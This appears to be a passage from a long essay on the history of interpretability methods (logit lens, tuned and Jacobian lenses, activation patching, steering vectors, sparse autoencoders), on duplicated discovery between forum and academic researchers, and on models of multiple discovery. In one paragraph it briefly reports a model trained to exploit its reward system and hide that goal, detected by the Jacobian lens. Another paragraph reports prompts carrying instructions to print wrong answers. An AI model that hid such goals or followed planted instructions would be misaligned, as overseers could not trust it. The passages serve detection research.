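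Geiger's path was similar. The causal scrubbing team had forgotten to cite his work on causal explanation. He co-wrote a paper presented as a talk at BlackboxNLP in 2023, and he appeared with Nanda in NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2024), part of a workshop on intervening in AI models.

Geva's group may also have had an earlier link to the forum community. The 2022 paper on value vectors by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues lists Kevin Ro Wang as a co-author and an independent researcher. *Interpretability in the Wild*, one of the first mechanistic interpretability papers at an academic conference, has a lead author named Kevin Wang. If they are the same person, the group had a collaborator with ties to the forum community around the time it left nostalgebraist out of the 2022 paper's references, which would make ignorance an even less likely explanation for the omission. But a matching name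 is not proof, and Wang could have joined that community after his work on value vectors.

Apart from this possible link, the contacts date from 2023 or later. They show that members of the two communities could easily communicate once they tried, but not whether anyone was doing so in 2020.

### Where things stood in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, people from both communities were writing and meeting together regularly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Nanda and Casper were both among them, two years after Casper's criticism. In August of that year, Potts (2025) posted *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that the companies Anthropic and Goodfire were organizing. Potts,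 who is at Stanford, had worked with Geiger on causal explanation. The meeting invited people from both communities, though a meeting by invitation can still leave people out.

The label was also becoming less tied to one group. In a footnote, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) acknowledges that some people use the term for a particular research community, then defines it more broadly to include earlier and parallel work in NLP and computer vision. The broader meaning suits a review of methods, but it makes it harder to see from later writing that the groups once worked separately.

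Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that the alignment community might lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and take its funding elsewhere. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving this work lower priority, as Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recount in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. But a month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more interpretability research.

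Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, explained his team's new approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team starts from problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and asks where interpretability researchers have an advantage. He considers this a much broader question than whether something counts as interpretability. Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, also adopted probes because they worked, and called himself "a big convert to probes" in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. They are a basic tool of the older community, and NLP researchers were already using them in 2016.

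Surveys now treat the two literatures as one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 200 papers and devotes a section to vocabulary projection. It cites nostalgebraist for the logit lens, Elhage and colleagues for the residual stream, and Geva and colleagues for the view of feed-forward layers as memories. These credits are accurate, but they don't show that Geva and colleagues had also decoded the residual stream in 2020.

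The forum post is also used in teaching. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, a course chapter on the website of Bau's laboratory, credit the anonymous LessWrong post with the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model. By February 2026, the reading list in Northeastern University's *Week 1*, from a course on the same site, included *interpreting GPT* as required reading and described it as the foundational post on the logit lens. The paper by Elhage and colleagues was optional, and neither Kao and colleagues' BERT paper nor the 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues was listed.

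## Comparison cases: known ancestors and rediscovery in the other direction

Geva and colleagues probably hadn't read nostalgebraist's post when they decoded their model's intermediate layers in 2020, which would explain the missing citation. Both may have had the same idea because anyone who studied transformers closely would eventually have tried it. Later cases help to show whether researchers repeat work because they don't know about it or because it is an obvious next step. In one, two groups started from the same known technique and produced nearly identical work. In others, academics published first and forum writers followed.

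### Two repairs for the logit lens in March 2023

By 2023 the logit lens was well known, and so were its failures. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. nostalgebraist had tried to rescue it in 2021 by running the hidden state through the model's last layer before the readout:

LayerNorm(h(k) + F_L(h(k))) · W_U

Here F_L is the update that the last layer computes. Belrose and colleagues found that this helped only partly.

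Belrose and colleagues blamed the logit lens's failures partly on a constant that it leaves out. The lens sets the later layers' updates to zero, but those updates may not average out to zero. If the later layers always add roughly the same vector, the lens omits it and favors the wrong words at every position. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the final layer's averages. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was around 4 to 5 bits. Between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model, it was only 0.0068 bits. The other problem is that hidden states drift between distant layers, and a few coordinates with very high variance can distort the readout.

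The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix A_k and a constant vector b_k for each layer:

TunedLens(h(k)) = LayerNorm(A_k · h(k) + b_k) · W_U

Training starts from the identity matrix, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Training then brings the lens's predictions closer to the model's final ones over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's own output rather than the actual next word, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning things about the text that the model hasn't learned.

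Within days, Yom Din and colleagues posted the paper whose measurements on GPT-2 and BERT supplied some of the averages missing from nostalgebraist's post. They took 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, recorded the hidden states at one random position in each, and chose the matrix that minimizes

Σ ‖A_k · h(k) − h(L)‖²

where h(L) is the last layer's hidden state. This is ordinary linear regression without a constant term. It penalizes every mismatch between the two vectors, even one that hardly affects any word's score, whereas training the tuned lens penalizes only mismatches that change the predicted probabilities. Yom Din and colleagues could also map a hidden state to any later layer, not just the last. Otherwise the two methods are very close.

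Both groups got clear improvements. Yom Din and colleagues report their largest gains for BERT, where the plain readout had failed almost completely on masked words. In the first ten layers, the fitted map's top word was among the final model's top candidates between 8% and 52% of the time, depending on the layer and on how many candidates were counted. They also checked by hand, in 50 sentences, whether the top five words at each layer were grammatical in context. For the fitted map 85.4% were, compared with 52.8% for the plain readout. BERT's early layers therefore hold much information about the prediction, in coordinates that its output head can't decode directly.

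They also tested a practical use, stopping the computation once an early layer's prediction looks confident enough. With a target of 95% agreement with the full model, the plain readout saved about 1.4 of the 24 layers in a mid-sized GPT-2, and the fitted map saved about 3.3.

Belrose and colleagues ran the kind of causal test that all three works from 2020 lacked. They searched for the direction in a hidden state whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then for the next such direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions inside the model. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information the model also uses.

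Their attempt to detect malicious prompts is less convincing as a case for the tuned lens. They took prompts from nine tasks, added an instruction to print a wrong answer, and looked for unusual patterns in the predictions from layer to layer. The tuned lens detected the attack almost perfectly on several tasks and usually beat the logit lens. But an existing method that used only the hidden states of a middle layer did at least as well as the tuned lens on all but one task.

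### Who cited whom

In their tuned lens paper, Belrose and colleagues cite nostalgebraist's post as the source of the logit lens and thank nostalgebraist for "discussions leading to this paper". They describe the work by Yom Din and colleagues as simultaneous, and a later version of that group's paper, *Jump to Conclusions*, calls the tuned lens concurrent. Neither group could have found the other's paper before finishing its own, so a missing citation between the two would not have been informative.

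Yom Din and colleagues do not cite the post. They attribute the plain readout to earlier papers, including both papers on feed-forward layers led by their co-author Mor Geva. But the later version lists "logitlens" as a keyword, which makes it a hidden citation. They had encountered the term by then, though they may have got it from the paper by Elhage and colleagues, which they do cite.

Both groups knew they were building on the plain readout, though they traced it to different sources. They also had the same standard tools. Belrose and colleagues point out that researchers had used linear maps to stitch together layers from separate image models since 2015. Once people knew that the layers of a language model used different coordinates, fitting a linear map between them was about the simplest fix. A shared problem and an obvious way to attack it are therefore enough to explain this duplication,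 without any barrier between communities.

That weakens any argument that treats duplicated work as evidence of isolation, including for 2020. The original logit lens may still have been less obvious than the later work, because nostalgebraist and Geva's group first had to think of applying the final readout to the middle of the network, while Belrose and Yom Din had published failures to work from.

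### The J-lens

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed another matrix to put between the hidden state and the readout. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. It records how much each number in an output changes when one makes a tiny change to each number in an input. The matrix for layer k is

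J_k = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(k, t)

where h(k, t) is the hidden state at layer k and position t, and the average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. The readout is then the usual one:

JLens(h(k)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_k · h(k)))

If J_k were the identity matrix, this method would be the logit lens. The main difference from the tuned lens is that researchers compute J_k as a derivative, which measures what a hidden state causes, instead of fitting the matrix by regression, which finds whatever correlates with the hidden state.

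For example, suppose an early layer holds a number b that is 1 in texts about basketball and 0 in all others. In 80% of the basketball texts, later layers get "Chicago" from elsewhere in the passage and set a second number, c, to 1. In all other texts, c is 0. Fitting c to b by least squares gives c = 0.8b, so a lens based on regression would show "Chicago" in a layer that contained nothing about it. But changing b slightly has no effect on c, so the derivative is 0 and the J-lens would not show "Chicago".

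Including later positions also matters, because a model may store something several words before it appears in the output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in the quantitative tests. Most of the measured improvement came from including later positions.

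Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to large production models. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4+17)*2+7, the intermediate results 21, 42 and 49 appeared in order. Replacing the internal concept "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this goal, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated prompts, while the logit lens showed neither. The reviewer replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, so the claims probably don't depend on something peculiar to Claude.

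A LessWrong user got the opposite result on the two smallest versions of GPT-2. The user compared how highly each lens ranked the word that the model would finally predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in one model and at 22 of 23 in the other. The user had fitted it on only 30 text sequences, but a lack of data may not explain the result. Fitting it on 150 hardly changed the result for the smaller model, and the reviewer thought that ten prompts of 128 tokens each seemed to work well.

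The choice of model may matter more. The plain lens already works well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a Jacobian to correct, and it is best at predicting the next word. That can't be the whole explanation, because the J-lens also did worse than the plain lens when the user tested it on the next five tokens. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether smaller models have the structure they found in large ones, so both results may be right for the models tested.

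Averaging also limits what the J-lens can detect. If strengthening some direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the rest, the average effect is zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) develop this into a general account of which directions the method favors. They call these directions coherent and relate them to Lyapunov modes, which describe how small disturbances to a dynamical system grow over time. The J-lens paper, published on a company's web page, was public by July 13, when *J-Space* (2026), an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, discussed the method. Ostrow and colleagues, who work at MIT and Cornell, posted their theory about three months later, in October 2026.

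Gurnee and colleagues also draw openly on both literatures. They credit the logit lens with the basic premise, the tuned lens with the idea of a linear map for each layer, and Hernandez and colleagues with averaging Jacobians over examples. They cite Dar and colleagues for projecting weights into the vocabulary, and note that researchers applied the same projection to value vectors before applying it to other learned directions. Olah's 2023 summary on the same website mentioned neither.

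The coverage is still imprecise in places. It mentions "linear shortcut probes" that predict later token positions. This sounds like *Jump to Conclusions*, which uses "linear shortcut" in several headings, but that paper's maps skip layers, not positions.

### Sparse Readout Prism

A fitted lens's output can depend on the text used to fit it, a weakness that nostalgebraist's version avoids. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted J-lenses to English and to Chinese text and used them to read the same hidden states. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses' top words differed on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. For two lenses fitted to different texts in the same language, the top words differed on at most 10% of prompts.

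Gurnee and colleagues took English words in the readout of a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was working in English internally. The results of He and colleagues make that inference unsafe unless it also holds for lenses fitted to other languages.

Their own method splits a word's score into parts. Each word has one row e in the unembedding matrix, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites it as

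e = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

where μ is the average row, the vectors d are features shared by many words, most of the numbers z are zero, and r is what remains unexplained. Because the score is the product h · e, it splits up in the same way. The term h · μ is the same for every word, so it cancels when one compares two words. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The features accounted for 20.43 points, the remainder for −0.06, and the most important features concerned software defects.

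This can reveal agreement that the top words don't show, as it did with the two lenses for "London". At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the top words from the English and Chinese lenses differed on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both words on 75%. But the reconstruction is far from perfect. When He and colleagues replaced the whole unembedding matrix of one small Gemma model with its reconstruction, the top word stayed the same only 33% of the time.

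He and colleagues are at Cambridge, but their references are nearly the opposite of what one would expect from an academic group. They cite nostalgebraist's post for direct vocabulary projection, and also cite a 2024 web article by Thong Nguyen on "logit prisms", another way to break down a model's output. They cite academic work on lenses from 2023 onward, including a paper Geva co-wrote, but not her 2020 or 2022 papers on feed-forward layers or the paper by Dar and colleagues.

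*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) uses vocabulary from both lines of work. It describes its method as an extension of the logit lens, and its subtitle refers to "key-value features", which recalls the title of Geva's 2020 paper.

### Activation patching

Activation patching might seem to be an academic technique that the newer community reinvented, but its history looks more like lost credit than rediscovery.

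In April 2020, Jesse Vig, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues posted a study of gender bias in GPT-2 that already contained the essential operation. They ran the model on "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". They then ran it on "The man said that", copied the value of one neuron from this second run into the first, and measured how the ratio between the pronouns changed:

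effect = (ratio after copying ÷ original ratio) − 1

If copying the neuron raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.20 to 0.25, for instance, the effect would be 0.25, because the ratio rose by 25%. By repeating this for many neurons and attention heads, researchers could locate the parts of the model that carried the bias.

The same month, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts posted a paper that used what they called interchange interventions. They copied an internal vector from one example to another and checked whether the model's answer changed in the way a simple logical account of the task predicted. The other group used the same operation to measure how much a component contributes, while Geiger, Richardson and Potts used it to test a hypothesis about what a component represents.

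Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau, Belinkov and a colleague. They added noise to the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that GPT could no longer recall the city. They then restored individual hidden states from a clean run to see which ones brought the answer back. This is the same idea with the roles of the two runs changed.

Meng and Bau's paper cites Vig's 2020 paper, and Belinkov co-wrote both. Anyone who learned the technique from Meng and Bau could therefore have found the earlier work in their references. Nanda credited a real source, though not the earliest, and nobody had to reinvent the technique. The later community kept using the method but lost track of its origin, much as later academics did with the BERT paper by Kao and colleagues.

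### Steering vectors

Steering vectors are a similar case, in which the forum post came about a year after the academic paper. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden states to change what it writes. In May 2022, Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters showed that they could find a vector that made GPT-2 produce almost any chosen sentence, without changing the model's weights. They found each vector by gradient descent, adjusting it until the model produced the chosen sentence. They also used arithmetic on these vectors to turn negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa.

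In May 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues posted a simpler method on LessWrong. They ran GPT-2 on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new text:

new hidden state = h + c · (h_Love − h_Hate)

The number c controls the strength of the steering. Getting the vector takes two runs of the model and no optimization, so it uses much less compute than searching for one. The new part was getting a useful vector directly from a pair of ordinary prompts. Earlier work had already added vectors to steer frozen models and used differences between vectors to change sentiment.

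Turner and colleagues made roughly that distinction themselves. In the academic version of their work, posted in August 2023, they cite Subramani and colleagues and contrast their own method with earlier ones that learned the vectors. They were knowingly extending earlier work by then, though it is unclear from the paper whether they knew about that work when they first tried the idea. They didn't present steering vectors as their invention.

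### Sparse dictionary learning

Dictionary learning is the strongest candidate for a rediscovery by the forum side. Sparse autoencoders are one form of it. In general, the method approximates each hidden state x as

x ≈ D · α

where the columns of D are the directions and α gives the amount of each. Researchers choose both to keep the error ‖x − D · α‖² small while also penalizing large or numerous entries in α, so that most of them are zero.

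Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to BERT's hidden states in a paper posted in March 2021. They found directions that corresponded to particular word meanings in the lower layers and to more abstract patterns in the higher ones. NLP researchers had earlier done something similar with static word vectors. The 2021 paper cites two such studies from 2018, one of which recovered the separate senses of a word.

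In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on LessWrong that proposed sparse autoencoders for the same purpose. The method used on BERT solves a small optimization problem for each hidden state, whereas an autoencoder learns a second network that computes α from x in one step. This difference matters in practice with billions of hidden states, but the decomposition has the same form. The motivation was also similar, since Sharkey and colleagues hoped to separate concepts that share neurons. They tested the method mainly on artificial data with known answers, which the BERT study had not done.

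In a September 2023 paper, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom were active on the forum, applied sparse autoencoders to language models at greater length. They cited both Yun's and Sharkey's work as earlier attempts to learn such dictionaries, and named Sharkey's report as their motivation. So within nine months of the forum report, people building on it also knew about the 2021 academic paper.

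This doesn't show whether Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had read the BERT study by December 2022. They could easily have arrived at the method without it, because sparse coding had been a standard technique in neuroscience since the 1990s. Yun's co-author Olshausen had helped invent the technique.

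## How much duplication to expect without any separation

Scientists sometimes make the same discovery separately even when nothing stops them from reading each other's work. Some of the overlap between LessWrong and academic NLP would therefore probably have happened even if each group had read the other's work. Historians and sociologists have collected examples of multiple discovery for over a century. Their data suggest that a typical result has no duplicate, but important ones quite often do.

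### Ripeness or chance

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telephone and natural selection. About 90 entries name exactly two discoverers. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that the existing state of knowledge largely determines what people discover next. For example, once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was likely to combine them, and at least five inventors have a claim to the steamboat.

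One weakness of the list is that some of its duplicates are only loosely the same. It counts Kant's and Laplace's theories of how the solar system formed as one discovery, though Laplace's was more detailed. Another weakness is that some duplicates are far apart in time, such as Mendel's results on heredity in 1865 and those of three botanists in 1900.

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, went further than Ogburn and Thomas and claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. In John Hedley Brooke's summary of one of Merton's arguments, scientists worry about priority because they know that somebody else could make the discovery first, and a lone discovery is a multiple that the first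 announcement prevented. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a successful announcement removes the evidence that others were working toward the same discovery.

The theory of multiple discovery was itself discovered independently more than once. Merton lists Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many who had noticed the pattern, and traces the theory's main ideas back to Francis Bacon.

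The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested whether chance could produce the same data. Suppose that each possible discovery has many potential discoverers, and that each of them has a small chance of making it. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(n discoverers) = e^(−μ) · μⁿ / n!

where μ is the average number of discoverers. With μ = 1, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, one person makes another 37%, two people make 18%, and three or more make the remaining 8%.

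Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, that a Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the number of discoverers in both Merton's collection and the 1922 list. About 60% of the entries on the 1922 list have exactly two discoverers. A Poisson distribution gives that share among multiples when μ is about 1.4, in which case a quarter of possible discoveries would never be made. This is a rough calculation from an incomplete list, but Simonton reached a similar conclusion in 1978, when he argued that many potential discoveries fail to happen and that scientific progress is much less inevitable than Merton's side believed. In 1979 he compared three explanations using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the data best, followed by ripeness and then individual genius.

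The good fit doesn't settle the dispute, because we can't count the discoveries that were never made. Simulations with different assumptions about how scientists communicate can produce the same proportions of double and triple discoveries but different numbers of missed ones. Ripeness and chance are also compatible, since new tools may raise the average number of people who would find something, while luck determines how many of them do.

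### How often researchers get scooped

A list of duplicates shows that they happen, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that also counted the results without duplicates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%.

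Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, usually deposit their models in a shared database before publication, so we can see when two teams have been working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins.

The rate is higher for important problems. The group of related proteins with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the median group. Clancy suggests the chance of being scooped on an important paper might be 10% a year, which would leave a 12% chance that nobody else makes the discovery within 20 years.

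None of these figures comes from interpretability. Anyone could download GPT-2 in 2020, and decoding its middle layers took little code, so more people could have found the logit lens than could have worked out the structure of a typical protein. But few people could have known in advance that the logit lens would be worth finding.

### A simple model of duplication

Suppose that other groups would reach a result at an average rate of λ per year if they hadn't heard of it, and that news of it takes τ years to reach them. Divide the delay into n short intervals. The chance that no group gets there in one interval is about 1 − λτ/n, and the chance that none does in all n intervals is (1 − λτ/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches e^(−λτ), so

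P(at least one duplicate) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

The first rate in the table is roughly that of the ordinary papers in Clancy's review, the second is close to his guess for important papers, and the other two are hypothetical rates for easier or more popular ideas.

| Rate λ, per year | News takes 4 months | News takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 18% |
| 1 | 28% | 86% |
| 3 | 63% | over 99% |

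Nobody has measured λ for the logit lens. Three works applied a model's final readout to its earlier layers within about 11 months. That is two repeats after the first, which suggests a λ of roughly two a year, but a count of two is compatible with anything from about 0.3 to 8 a year. The estimate is probably also too high, since the logit lens drew attention as an example because it had duplicates.

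The chance of a duplicate depends only on the product of λ and τ. It is 63% when λ = 3 and the delay is four months, and also when λ = 0.5 and the delay is two years. The first case is an obvious idea that spreads fairly quickly, and the second is a less obvious idea that spreads slowly. Because the chance is the same in both, observing a single duplicate doesn't help distinguish them.

A larger set of results could help distinguish a short delay from a long one. If ten forum results each had λ = 1 per year, we would expect about three to have duplicates with a four-month delay and about nine with a two-year delay. This would require an independent estimate of how easy the results were to find.

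Another approach is to compare how often academics duplicated forum results that were also on arXiv with how often they duplicated those that weren't. A higher rate for the forum-only results would suggest that academics duplicated them because news of them spread slowly. The comparison would have to allow for importance, because forum writers are more likely to put their most important results on arXiv, and other people are also more likely to find those results independently.

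An independent duplicate of a long and unusual analysis would be much better evidence of poor communication than a duplicate of the logit lens. Increasing the delay from four months to two years makes a duplicate of a hard result (λ = 0.1) 5.5 times as likely. The same increase makes a duplicate of an easy result (λ = 3) only 1.6 times as likely, because one was already likely within four months.

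If researchers unknowingly duplicate a post long after it appeared, that suggests news of it spread slowly. If everyone heard about a result within four months, we would expect nobody to start duplicating it after that. Academics decomposed feed-forward matrices in 2026, more than three years after Millidge and Black's post. If they didn't know about the post, that gap is better evidence of slow news than the four months between nostalgebraist's post and the paper by Geva and colleagues.

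### What the model leaves out

Let r be the number of years from having an idea to publishing it. A group that has the idea just before hearing of the original result may still publish r years later, so duplicates can appear up to τ + r after the original. Even if news spread instantly, the chance of at least one duplicate would be 1 − e^(−λr), which is 39% for λ = 1 and r = 0.5 (six months of work). So Geva and colleagues could have published the same finding in December 2020 even if every NLP researcher had read the forum post on the day it went up.

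News also reaches different people at different times. Suppose that λ = 1 and that half of the potential discoverers read the forum every day, while the other half hear about a result two years later. Only the second half can duplicate it, at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the chance of duplication is 63%, compared with 86% if everyone heard two years late. A separation between communities causes duplication only if enough people on the uninformed side are likely to have the same idea.

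A long separation can make duplication less likely. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides became less similar with each year of the war, as the scientists drifted toward different subjects. Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague, whose compatriots had done a lot of work on such problems.

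In the model's terms, isolation increases τ but gradually reduces λ. Forum writers and academics duplicated each other's work in 2020 partly because they were studying the same kind of model and had noticed the same gap in earlier research. Merton explains multiples in general the same way, arguing that scientists who have never met make the same discoveries because they are responding to the same intellectual influences.

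The closest thing to an experiment on τ is a change in US patent rules. The patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which could take years, and then began disclosing them after 18 months. According to a study that Clancy cites, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. Faster disclosure prevented some duplication, but most continued. Inventors may not have read the disclosed applications, and a patent claim can overlap with an earlier one without being a rediscovery, so this is only a rough guide to what would happen if academics got forum results sooner.

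People can also count only the duplicates they notice. If someone notices each duplicate with probability s, the chance of knowing about at least one is 1 − e^(−λτs). With λ = 1, a two-year delay and s = 20%, that is 33%, although the true chance of a duplicate is 86%. LessWrong readers learned of Kao and colleagues' work decoding BERT's layers only because a commenter happened to find the paper. Simonton thinks historians have missed many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. The counts also exclude researchers who find the earlier work in time and abandon their own project.

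Anyone who collects cases of duplication will tend to overlook the many forum posts that no academic repeated, which can make duplication look more common than it is. Without a count of those posts, we cannot tell whether the known cases are a large share of forum results or a few exceptions.

### How quickly word of the logit lens spread

The best available count of interest in the post is the dated list of forum posts and comments that link to it.

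| Year | Links to *interpreting GPT* |
|---|---|
| 2020, from August | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 |
| 2022 | 12 |
| 2023 | 20 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 14 |
| 2026, to late July | 10 |

Even on the forum, most links to the post came after 2021, partly because interpretability research grew. Only six posts or comments linked to it in the first 16 months, so an academic who occasionally looked at LessWrong could easily have missed it.

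One commenter under *interpreting GPT* guessed that it was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature and asked for statistics, but nobody replied with any. The guess is plausible because many papers name the post as the source of the logit lens. A breakdown of citations by year and venue would be more useful, since it would show whether NLP researchers started citing the post later than people at machine learning conferences did.

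Such a count would be difficult to make. The forum post *citability of lesswrong and the alignment forum* says its writer knew of no easy way to cite either site in academic papers, although MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, had one. A commenter on the post described checking Google Scholar by hand and merging entries for the same work that it had listed separately. An automatic count of citations to a forum post could therefore be too low.

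The papers by Elhage et al. and Dar et al. cited the post about 16 and 25 months after it appeared, which gives a crude estimate of τ. With λ = 1, those delays would give a 74% and an 88% chance of a duplicate. But a citation shows only that its authors knew of the post by then, and they may have learned of it long before. Other academics took longer to hear of it or never did, and they don't appear in a list of people who cited it.

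Existing statistical studies of publications and citations don't fill the gap. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research on the subject since 2015, but growth in a field is weak evidence of who reads it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses author and venue records from the ACL Anthology and DBLP, two databases of computer science papers, but it concerns the gap between safety and ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also studies broader divisions. None of the three isolates interpretability, and neither does Saphra's count of citations at ICML, which covers machine learning as a whole.

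*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares two other fields, research on reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, and older research on how to evaluate generated text. Among papers from 2025, the average cited work was 3.6 years old in the reward model literature and 5.0 years old in the literature on evaluation metrics. The paper presents this as further evidence that reward model researchers overlook insights from before large language models became popular. It also sorts citations into research areas by the conference or journal where the cited paper appeared. Applying that method to interpretability would require adding forum posts separately, because they have no such venue.

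### What duplication costs and what it gives

Merton quotes followers of the French social thinker Saint-Simon, who worried in the late 1820s that isolated researchers were wasting effort by repeating experiments that others had already done. Merton accepts that such repetition may be wasteful when a problem is routine, but thinks it often isn't when a problem is hard, because several attempts make it more likely that someone will succeed.

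If each team working on a problem has a 30% chance of solving it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two teams and 66% with three. Each additional team adds less, and going from ten teams to eleven raises the chance only from 97% to 98%. Merton thought there must be a best amount of duplication for each kind of problem, but admitted that he didn't know how to calculate it.

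This argument does little to justify the duplication of the logit lens. One person with a notebook could try the idea, so it didn't need several teams. For the same reason, duplicating it wasted little effort. For Geva and colleagues, it was a single analysis in a paper mostly about other things.

Merton's other arguments fit the case better. A published discovery can go unnoticed, so announcing it again improves its chances of reaching people. nostalgebraist's post reached readers on the forum, and Geva and colleagues then presented much the same finding at an NLP conference. Many people who read one would never have seen the other.

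A second discovery can also confirm the first. Geva and colleagues used a different model and a random sample of text, so the gradual formation of a prediction was not a quirk of GPT-2 or of the examples in the post. If they hadn't read the post, they also didn't know what result to expect.

Accidental checks like this are valuable because deliberate ones seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study that coded alignment papers, some of them on mechanistic interpretability, for several signs of good practice. Independent verification was missing from every paper. The pilot is only an early indication, because the full study is meant to cover at least 30 papers from four areas.

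Accidental replication is a poor substitute for planned replication. Merton notes that people sometimes arrive at the same error independently. The forum post and the 2020 paper both relied on the assumption that the last layer's readout was suitable for earlier layers, so their agreement can't confirm it, and work on the tuned lens later showed that it often fails. The two works also reported different measurements. Someone deliberately replicating the post could have used the same measurements on a random sample, or looked for models on which the method failed.

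The waste is more serious when people rediscover a method without the criticism of it. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic interpretability researchers have been repeating old debates as well as old methods. NLP researchers had already learned, for example, that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Anyone who reinvents probing without reading that work is likely to make the same mistake.

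The other main harm is lost credit. Merton found that few scientists react calmly when they learn that one of their best results is "only" a rediscovery. An American information service for biologists in the 1950s listed sparing them this distress as one of its functions. For the logit lens, Kao and colleagues have probably lost the most credit, because later histories usually omit their earlier paper.
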